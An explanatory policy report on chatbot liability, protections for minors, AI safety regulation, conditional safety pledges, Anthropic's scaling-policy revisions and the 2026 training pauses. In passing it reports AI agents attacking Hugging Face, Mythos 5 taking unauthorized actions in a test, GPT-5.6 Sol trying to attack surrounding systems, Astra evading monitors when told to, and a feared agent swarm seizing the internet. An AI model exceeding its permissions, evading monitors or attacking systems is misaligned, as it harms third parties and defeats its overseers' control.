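4. A's records show the benefit. Suppose serious incidents fell from a rate of five a year to two. If a court values each one at $10 million, the safeguard prevents $30 million of harm a year.
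5. The family also has to show that the safeguard would have mattered in their case. It prevents three incidents in five, so it would more likely than not have protected their child. If it prevented only two in five, A would still be the safer product, but the family could lose on this point.

B's developer can reasonably reply that a fall from five incidents to two could easily be chance, that the two products may attract different users, and that age estimates sometimes lock adults out of things they are entitled to use.

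A's safeguard can change B's behavior before anybody sues. Suppose that without A's example, a family harmed by B would have a 5 percent chance of winning $10 million. Copying the safeguard would cost B's developer $2 million and prevent three incidents, saving $1.5 million in expected damages, for a net loss of $0.5 million. If A's example raises a family's chance of winning to 30 percent, the saving rises to $9 million and the developer comes out $7 million ahead, even though customer demand hasn't changed.

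B's developer can't avoid liability just by showing that most chatbots lack the safeguard. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a negligence case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a gale because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Judge Learned Hand wrote of radio sets that "some had them, some did not", but still held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

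Federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a company's later improvement to prove that its earlier product was defective, because allowing this would discourage repairs. The rule usually doesn't cover other companies' improvements, so a plaintiff can sometimes use a rival's safeguard as evidence when the defendant's own later repair would be excluded.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

The test applies only to products, and chatbot developers argue that they sell a service, or that a chatbot's answers are speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after talking to the company's chatbots for ten months.

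In its *Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims go ahead. Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI is a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included missing age checks, humanlike mannerisms and the lack of a way to exclude indecent content. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

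The distinction between an app and its ideas affects which of a rival's safeguards a plaintiff can use. An age check is clearly part of the app. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving a particular answer is closer to the ideas, and a developer will say that a lawsuit over a missing filter is about speech. But Garcia's lawyers called the lack of both age checks and obscenity filters design defects that had nothing to do with permissible speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

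Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the ruling as an extension of earlier social media decisions, in which courts looked at how the software worked. But the ruling is preliminary and comes from one trial judge, who had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it.

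OpenAI is now contesting the same point in three lawsuits in Florida over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT isn't a product, and that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information.

The Florida State cases bear on third-party safety. Florida's product liability law already covers foreseeable bystanders, as Conway's order notes. If courts apply it to chatbots, a filter that protects strangers will save its developer money, even though customers won't pay for it. Some senators from both parties want to go further and pass a statute that makes developers liable, with both civil and criminal penalties, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

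### What the complaints compare

The best-known complaints have relied mostly on other kinds of comparison, though Garcia's does cite another company's caution. In 2021 Google refused to release LaMDA, a chatbot model that Character.AI's founders had worked on there, and gave its safety and fairness policies as the reason. Garcia presented this as evidence that the founders knew of the danger when they left to start their own company.

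The same history also counted against Google, because its employees had studied the risks of such models and Conway found that their research could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective. A nervous lawyer might conclude that a company is better off not studying the risks, but the law should not discourage that research.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint compares ChatGPT's responses to different requests, alleging that it firmly refused to provide copyrighted text but kept talking to Adam about suicide. The Raines also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety tests so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. *Litigation Case Study*, by the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group on Garcia's side, similarly blames Character.AI's design on the race to dominate the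 chatbot market.

In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* grouped the Raines' case with 11 others. The petition lists alleged defects such as ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its flattery and its constant availability. The list doesn't cite any competitor as a better example.

State attorneys general have mostly judged OpenAI against its own claims. Eight of them sued on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their examples include the app's age rating of 12 or 13 and an unkept promise to spend more computing power on safety research. Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. Such lawsuits make false safety advertising expensive, which gives buyers more reason to believe the advertising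 that remains but also gives developers a reason to promise less.

For now, the idea that one developer's safeguard raises the legal standard for the others is mainly a prediction about how trials will go. Experts will have to show a jury what was feasible, and they could use figures from public comparisons like Gray Swan's.

The California litigation keeps growing and had reached 33 coordinated cases by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI had supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it. A February order paused every case until a single judge took over. This delayed the earliest cases, but that judge's view on whether ChatGPT is a product will now affect all of them. The attorneys general's cases, including one that Florida filed in June, are in nine state courts, which may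 well disagree.

### What prompted the protections for minors

Developers have added many protections for young users without waiting for a verdict. The table lists the main ones up to January 2026, by date of announcement or launch.

| Date | Developer | Protection | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Google | Content limits for teenagers on Bard, now Gemini | Google's decision to admit teenagers |
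| October 2024 | Character.AI | Crisis-line messages, stricter model settings for minors | Garcia's lawsuit, the same day |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Separate model for teenagers | A lawsuit by Texas families, three days earlier |
| March 2025 | Character.AI | Activity reports for parents | A promise made in December |
| May 2025 | Google | Parental control of Gemini for children under 13 | Google's decision to admit them |
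| August 2025 | Meta | No talk of self-harm or romance with teenagers | A Reuters investigation and a letter from 44 attorneys general |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | The Raines' lawsuit, five weeks earlier |
| October 2025 | Meta | Parental controls for AI characters announced | A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry; OpenAI's controls, 18 days earlier |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | No open-ended chat for minors | More lawsuits, the FTC inquiry and a Senate bill |
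| January 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction | A promise made in September |
| January 2026 | Meta | Teenagers' access to AI characters suspended | A child safety trial about to start; Character.AI's ban, two months earlier |

Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta took all nine of their steps after a lawsuit or official pressure, or to keep a promise made after one. Meta took its last two soon after rivals took similar steps, so it may have been partly imitating them. Google added its protections when it opened its chatbot to younger users, and opening it to them is also a way to win customers early.

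A safety feature released after a lawsuit was not necessarily caused by it. A company that releases parental controls five weeks after being sued had probably started work on them before the suit. But if companies added these features mainly to compete for worried parents, we would expect more of them to appear without a legal threat.

Companies may soon find it hard to call age checks impractical. In August 2026 Meta settled a case that state attorneys general had brought over harm to teenagers on Instagram and Facebook. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta has a year to become able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy. If it succeeds, chatbot developers will be faced with a working example that covers an enormous number of users. An independent auditor will examine the results, but the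 states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so plaintiffs in other cases may never see the best evidence.

### How rules pick up existing practice

A legislature can also require what careful companies already do. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots signed in October 2025, requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Character.AI had introduced a reminder a year earlier that appeared after an hour of use, and OpenAI had added break reminders in August 2025.

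The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A code of practice from July 2025 offers them one way to comply. Its signatories "commit to adopting a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", and the code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond accepted best practice. So when one developer proves that a better method works, the standard can rise for every signatory without a new law.

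The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission gained powers to enforce these duties in August 2026. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by September 1.

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that describes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

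The EU's rule does more than California's to help the first developer to adopt a safeguard. Under the EU's wording, a safeguard that only one developer uses can already count as the state of the art. California's wording refers to "consensus," so a safeguard carries little weight there until other developers have adopted it, and even then a developer only has to explain its approach.

SB 53 also turns a developer's promises into legal duties, which may encourage developers to make more cautious promises. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its statutory obligations. It can therefore revise its voluntary safety policy without necessarily changing its legal duties. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine a developer 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about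 $2 billion for Anthropic at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

### How a compulsory standard can pay

Salop and Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. The rule only has to raise the market price by more than it raises the company's cost per unit. Unlike in a price war, the company doesn't have to lose money first or drive its rivals out of business.

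Suppose a safety program costs $20 million a year, however many customers a developer has. A developer with 20 million customers spends $1 per customer on it, while a rival with one million would have to spend $20 per customer.

Without the program, the small developer can serve a customer for $50 a year, and competition from it keeps the market price at $50. The large developer's other costs are $45, so it earns $4 per customer if it runs the program voluntarily. If the program becomes compulsory, the small developer must charge $70 to break even. The large developer, which already runs the program, can then raise its price toward $70 and earn up to $24 per customer.

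This gives a developer a reason to adopt a costly safeguard early if it expects the law to require that safeguard later. It also gives others a reason to distrust a developer that asks for regulation, because sincere and cynical companies may ask for the same rule.

Meta's settlement gives states a financial incentive to impose similar rules on its rivals. Meta will pay the states $12 billion, plus about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by "substantively equivalent obligations". Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. The bounty would raise the average payment to each attorney general from about $235 million to $333 million.

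The settlement can also be defended as a way out of a race to the bottom. A teenager shut out of Instagram at night can open TikTok instead, and Meta has agreed to stricter limits on night access and daily use if its rivals are bound too. But the money gives states a reason to settle with rivals even on poor terms. A month later TikTok settled with Alabama, promising $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller finds TikTok's product commitments fairly weak compared with Meta's, despite some identical wording.

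### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics say Anthropic and OpenAI want safety rules for the same commercial reason. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, warned of regulatory capture, in which large AI companies could use safety to obtain rules that favor them. *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026), a Korean article that draws partly on the Financial Times, reports his warning. Mills reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called the two companies' proposals a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let dominant developers write the standards. Elon Musk agrees with Amodei about slowing down but distrusts an oversight body led by the big developers.

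Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to shape the rules. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying, about triple what it spent a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, about double. Both were also preparing to go public, and *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, suggests that looking like cautious market leaders could help them raise money.

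Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Supporters add that the rules would bind the companies asking for them. That point is weaker than it sounds, because Salop and Scheffman's argument is about companies that accept a cost to impose a bigger one on others.

Size thresholds are a better answer. The small developer in the example above has revenue of $50 million, far below SB 53's $500 million threshold, so it would be exempt if SB 53 required the safety program. The price would then stay at $50 and the large developer would gain nothing. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 with that threshold in September 2025, which a company trying to crush start-ups would have had little reason to do.

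A threshold doesn't help large developers of open-weight models, and the critics have a stronger case about them. SB 53 requires these developers to publish their frameworks, which they can do as easily as anyone else. But a rule that required developers to filter every copy of a model, or to be able to recall it, would in effect ban the most capable open-weight models, and Anthropic and OpenAI would lose some of their cheapest competitors. Unfiltered copies do pose a real danger, though, and whether that danger justifies such a rule matters more than the motive for it.

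Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks such rules are largely unnecessary. According to 정, he believes competition and legal liability already give companies enough incentive to make AI safe. He doesn't object to independent evaluation, but he opposes a common pace and common rules for the industry. Meta also has a commercial interest in this position because it promotes open models.

Competition rewards reliability and data protection, but buyers show almost no interest in paying for safety that protects third parties. Liability could fill that gap if courts treat chatbots as products and let injured third parties sue. But liability works slowly and only after somebody has been hurt, and courts can't collect more than a company owns. Meta's record supports Zuckerberg on one point, because the company accepted new limits for teenagers once it faced a jury. Yet it did so about three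 weeks before the Korean report of his views, in a settlement that pays states to bind Meta's rivals to the same limits.

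## Safety pledges that depend on what rivals do

Meta accepted some of its limits on teenagers only on the condition that its rivals accept them too. Several AI developers have put a similar condition into their voluntary safety frameworks, which lets them relax a promised safeguard if a rival releases a comparable model without one.

### How the condition changes a promise

Suppose developers A and B sell similar models, and A is deciding whether to promise a strict filter to block help with biological weapons. If B has such a filter too, A loses $20 million a year in sales by having one. If B doesn't, A loses $100 million a year, because annoyed customers can switch to B. Either way, the filter is worth $40 million a year to A in reputation, recruits and avoided lawsuits. A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B will sell its model without a filter. Under a conditional promise, A may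 remove its own filter once B has sold an unfiltered model for three months.

| A's promise | First-year result if B has a filter | If B has none | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | +$20 million | −$60 million | −$4 million |
| Conditional | +$20 million | −$15 million | +$9.5 million |

A would refuse the unconditional promise but make the conditional one, because the condition limits what it can lose by acting alone.

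The condition can also give B a reason to keep its filter. Suppose dropping the filter would save B $20 million a year and win it $80 million a year of A's business, but do $50 million of damage to its reputation. If A's promise is unconditional, B comes out $50 million ahead in the first year. If A will respond after three months, B wins only three months of A's business, worth $20 million, and ends up $10 million behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers sustain a slowdown in the same way, with each keeping to the slower pace only as long as its rival does.

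But if B doesn't care about its reputation, it drops the filter anyway, and three months later neither model has one. The less careful developer has then set the safety level for both. With ten developers, one careless company could release the other nine from their promises.

When A drops a safeguard because B has, the added risk depends on the kind of danger. An attacker who can already use B's unfiltered model gains little when A removes its filter too. But an accident at A, such as an agent escaping from its test environment, does harm however B tests its own agents. Suppose a careless developer has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident each year and a careful one 0.5 percent. The chance of at least one accident in a year is about 4 percent if both are careless and about 2.5 percent if only A is careful. A's care removes more than a third of the risk even if B changes nothing, so B's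 carelessness is a poor reason for A to be careless.

### The clauses developers have written

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this statement, but the full clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also stay "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

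These conditions stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to a careless rival's level, but they may still let it come close. If the rival has no filter, almost any filter is more protective. The condition on overall risk is more demanding, at least for accidents, because a second careless developer nearly always adds risk.

A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework doesn't require a separate public announcement if considering that risk makes them more lenient.

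Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the listed measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Meta's policy that month depended on rivals less directly. Meta reserved its most serious rating for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, so a model might not qualify if a rival's model already offered the same help.

Anthropic had widened its clause in October 2024, so three of the leading developers wrote explicit conditions about rivals within about six months. None appears to have announced that it was invoking its condition. In both February and July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others go ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. By then it had rewritten the promise itself, a bigger step than using the clause.

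### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

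The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund trace it through the policy's versions in their analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research organization.

| Version | When Anthropic promises to pause or delay | What a careless rival changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | When required safeguards are not ready | Anthropic may loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
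| 2.0, October 2024 | The same | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | When it has a significant lead, or when all close rivals are careful | The promise to delay does not apply |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing filters, access controls and security, and expects these to meet the standard it recommends for the industry.

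Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans are much further apart for AI that can automate research. It recommends that developers of such AI make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Insiders, including the chief executive, should not be able to get around the controls either. Anthropic itself plans to start ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyze logs of all its critical development work, and systematically test its models' alignment, publishing the findings with an outside review. It can do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

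Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that could double the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can. The duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."
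- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay until it does.

That leaves out the case where a rival is close behind and careless, or where Anthropic can't tell how careful it is. With several developers near the frontier, this is probably the most common case. Uncertainty also favors going ahead, because Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence before either duty applies, but the first duty ends if Anthropic merely stops believing it has a lead.

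The definition of "highly capable" may soon matter in practice. Even if Anthropic agreed with Cotra that it has already reached that point, it would have to delay as the leader only if it had clear evidence that OpenAI and Google were not about to reach it too.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has changed its starting point. It used to begin with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not keep up. It now begins with weaker ones and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. In the example, this is like A waiting to install its filter until B has one. If B makes the same promise, both can wait forever without breaking their word. Under the old kind of promise, two developers that started with filters would both have kept them.

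### Risk reports and roadmaps

Anthropic added two public documents to make up for the weaker promise. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists non-binding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will grade its progress in public and try not to lower a goal just because it has failed to meet it. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had met two goals by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. In June it introduced the 30-day retention rule that lost it goodwill with business customers, and the non-binding goal of finishing that report may have contributed to the rule.

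A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra danger. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk that rivals' models already pose.

Anthropic's chief executive and another officer normally approve the report. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose directors, must also approve the report. Anthropic must then compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to get governments to act. These requirements make the argument harder to use without drawing attention than it is under OpenAI's "baseline risk" test.

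Anthropic must get outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Since April 29 the trust has also been able to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers, which partly answers the complaint that Anthropic evaluates itself.

### Whether Anthropic dropped the pledge because it began to bind

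Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one developer can't control the total risk. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research or influence policy. Anthropic also said that Washington had shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness and economic growth, according to The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*. Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

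Critics say Anthropic gave up its promise when keeping it became burdensome, and the timing supports them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of being able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one. If a model had reached the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already published a report on that kind of risk for Opus 4.6, so this duty alone would probably not have stopped the company.

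Security was the bigger obstacle. The old policy required protection against theft by states for models with more advanced capabilities, and Anthropic now only recommends it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stressed how much effort even the existing protections had taken and argued that the highest standard was not currently possible. If he is right, the old promise might have forced a long pause. People who think a long pause is needed will see that as a reason to keep the promise.

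Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that all the developers give in to their incentives, and that Anthropic is the most striking case because it talked the most about safety. He also blames the companies for the race, which he thinks might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Williams and Freund make a milder version of this point. They argue that if the problem is that nobody can act alone, Anthropic's own reasoning supports a much stronger push for regulation.

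On the whole, though, Williams and Freund came to accept the change. They think Anthropic had three options. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They had never thought a pause very likely, and they prefer the third option because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding only a little risk even when it was adding a lot. They fault Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and they list some firm commitments it could still have made, such as a minimum level of safety staffing.

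They also see a loss, because governments could hardly have ignored a developer that stopped work, but will not react the same way to one that publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and then carries on.

### What other developers have done since

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. The evidence so far is mixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, but some of these changes came before Anthropic's. OpenAI added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic's revision.

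OpenAI has not publicly followed Anthropic in dropping a central promise. In May 2026 it published a separate document to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, and said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it was rewriting that framework. It cited the abilities of its new models and its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, and planned to cover training as well as release. The new text will show whether OpenAI keeps the rival clause.

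Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, contains the same argument about acting alone and still makes some commitments depend on what competitors do. It does not restore the company's old promise.

### Pauses that didn't wait for a rival

In the summer of 2026, both companies stopped some of their training without asking rivals to do the same. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its pause, which lasted two weeks according to both that paper and Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

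- July 20: OpenAI disclosed that it had cut off staff access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. It later restored limited access.
- After the Hugging Face attack: OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring.
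- August 18: OpenAI announced the pause. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.
- August 28: OpenAI restarted that run, while holding back some smaller ones.
- September 1: OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating.
- September 3: OpenAI released Astra to the public.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it built the safeguards that its framework requires for a Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) justified the release by the strength of the company's own safeguards and did not appeal to what rivals were doing. This is fairly good evidence that a written promise can have some force. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it was still working on the update two weeks before it rated Astra Critical.

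Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by Britain's AISI. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause six months earlier. In April it clarified that it could still pause if it chose to, and starting that month it moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

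A short pause sets a developer back only slightly in the race. In Gan's model, a two-week delay turns an even contest into one of about 51 to 49. The setback was probably even smaller for the two companies because they were responding to similar incidents at around the same time. Waiting months for protection against state-backed thieves, as Anthropic's old policy might have required, would set a developer back far more.

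Some of the costs will continue after the pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It said publicly in November that pausing had hurt it competitively and that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

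The pause did not settle whether Astra was safe. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behavior to several long-running projects, so the two-week pause cannot fully explain the improvement. OpenAI also acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to.

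Both companies also had selfish reasons to stop. An agent that breaks into another company's systems exposes its developer to lawsuits and government attention, and both companies were preparing to sell shares. Their decision to stop therefore shows that a developer will do so for a danger that has already embarrassed it, but is weaker evidence that one would stop for a danger that had not yet hurt anybody.

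Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier," because companies had made these decisions case by case. A rival can't plan around a pause that nobody promised, and may not hear of it until it is over. Anthropic announced its pause only afterward, so OpenAI could not have used it as a reason to extend its own.

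## Agreements that bind several developers at once

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, neither could count on the other to stop too. A rule that set the same limit for every developer would remove much of that uncertainty, and each developer would lose less by accepting it.

### What changes when everyone bears the cost

In the earlier example of developers A and B, a filter that blocks help with biological weapons costs A $20 million a year if B has one too, and $100 million if B doesn't. The extra $80 million is business that A loses to B. If a common rule requires both to have the filter, A keeps that business, so it pays $20 million for a filter worth $40 million to it. The $20 million cost remains because annoyed customers can still use less AI or go to a developer that the rule doesn't cover.

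The same reasoning applies to speed. In Gan's model of the race, only the gaps between developers' arrival dates affect who wins the commercial prize. A developer that falls three months behind an equal rival lowers its chance of winning from 50 to about 44 percent, but if both wait three months, their chances stay even. The risk of catastrophe also falls much further when everyone slows down. If one of Gan's three developers cuts capability research from 50 to 5 percent of its computing power, the risk drops from 75 to 65 percent. If a rule holds all three to 5 percent, it drops to 40 percent.

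Gan doubts that a voluntary promise to slow down would last, because each developer could still improve its odds by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful. When the danger is in their middle region, an agreement mainly has to let each developer see that the other is complying, though at lower levels of danger somebody has to punish cheating.

The penalty has to be large if cheating is hard to detect. Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by secretly breaking a limit, and inspectors have a 40 percent chance of catching it. A fine would deter the developer only if it were more than $5 billion. At that detection rate, the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act, about $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's revenue, would deter only violations worth less than $800 million. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching the developer, a fine of $2.3 billion would be enough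 to deter the $2 billion violation.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He defined pacing as developers taking enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders confirming that they have done so, rather than as a halt to training.

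His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
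3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Embedded evaluators could make the second step easier, because they can tell rivals that a company is keeping to a limit without revealing how it trains its models. But a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can send them away, perhaps just when it has something to hide.

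In his November essay, Amodei called for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of the frontier as a whole. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese article about the proposals and the hostile response to them, the government could stop a developer from training or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve its future models, and regulators could extend the wait.

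Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait. It applies to research meant to make future models more capable, while safety research can start at once. Amodei thinks even two weeks will prevent the tightest loop, in which a model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends.

The length of the wait matters more when new models come often. A developer that finishes four models a year would keep its newest one out of capability research for a total of 56 days under Anthropic's rule. Under a 90-day rule the total would be 360 days, so its capability researchers would nearly always be working with the previous model. Evaluators would also have to decide what counts as safety research, since a tool that finds bugs in training code can serve capability research too.

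Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial". *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him saying that no incident had caused it, and reports that the company will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't satisfactory by January. If rivals carry on, the delay is a real but fairly small sacrifice, since in Gan's model falling six weeks behind turns an even contest into one of about 47 to 53.

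### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan's account of the text, each company is to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
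- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board, also independent, to review what the auditors find

The signatories also agreed to hold regular meetings on safety standards, and said it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, and it doesn't require the companies to publish the audits.

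In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race. Each developer still chooses how much computing power to use for capability research, and finishing earlier improves its chance of winning the prize as much as it would without the accord. Making the four layers legally required wouldn't change this, because each developer would still choose its own speed.

The audits could also reduce risk by making safety research more productive. In the model, a 25 percent increase in productivity lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent. It would fall to 63 percent if developers kept to their old speed, but they respond to the lower danger by going faster.

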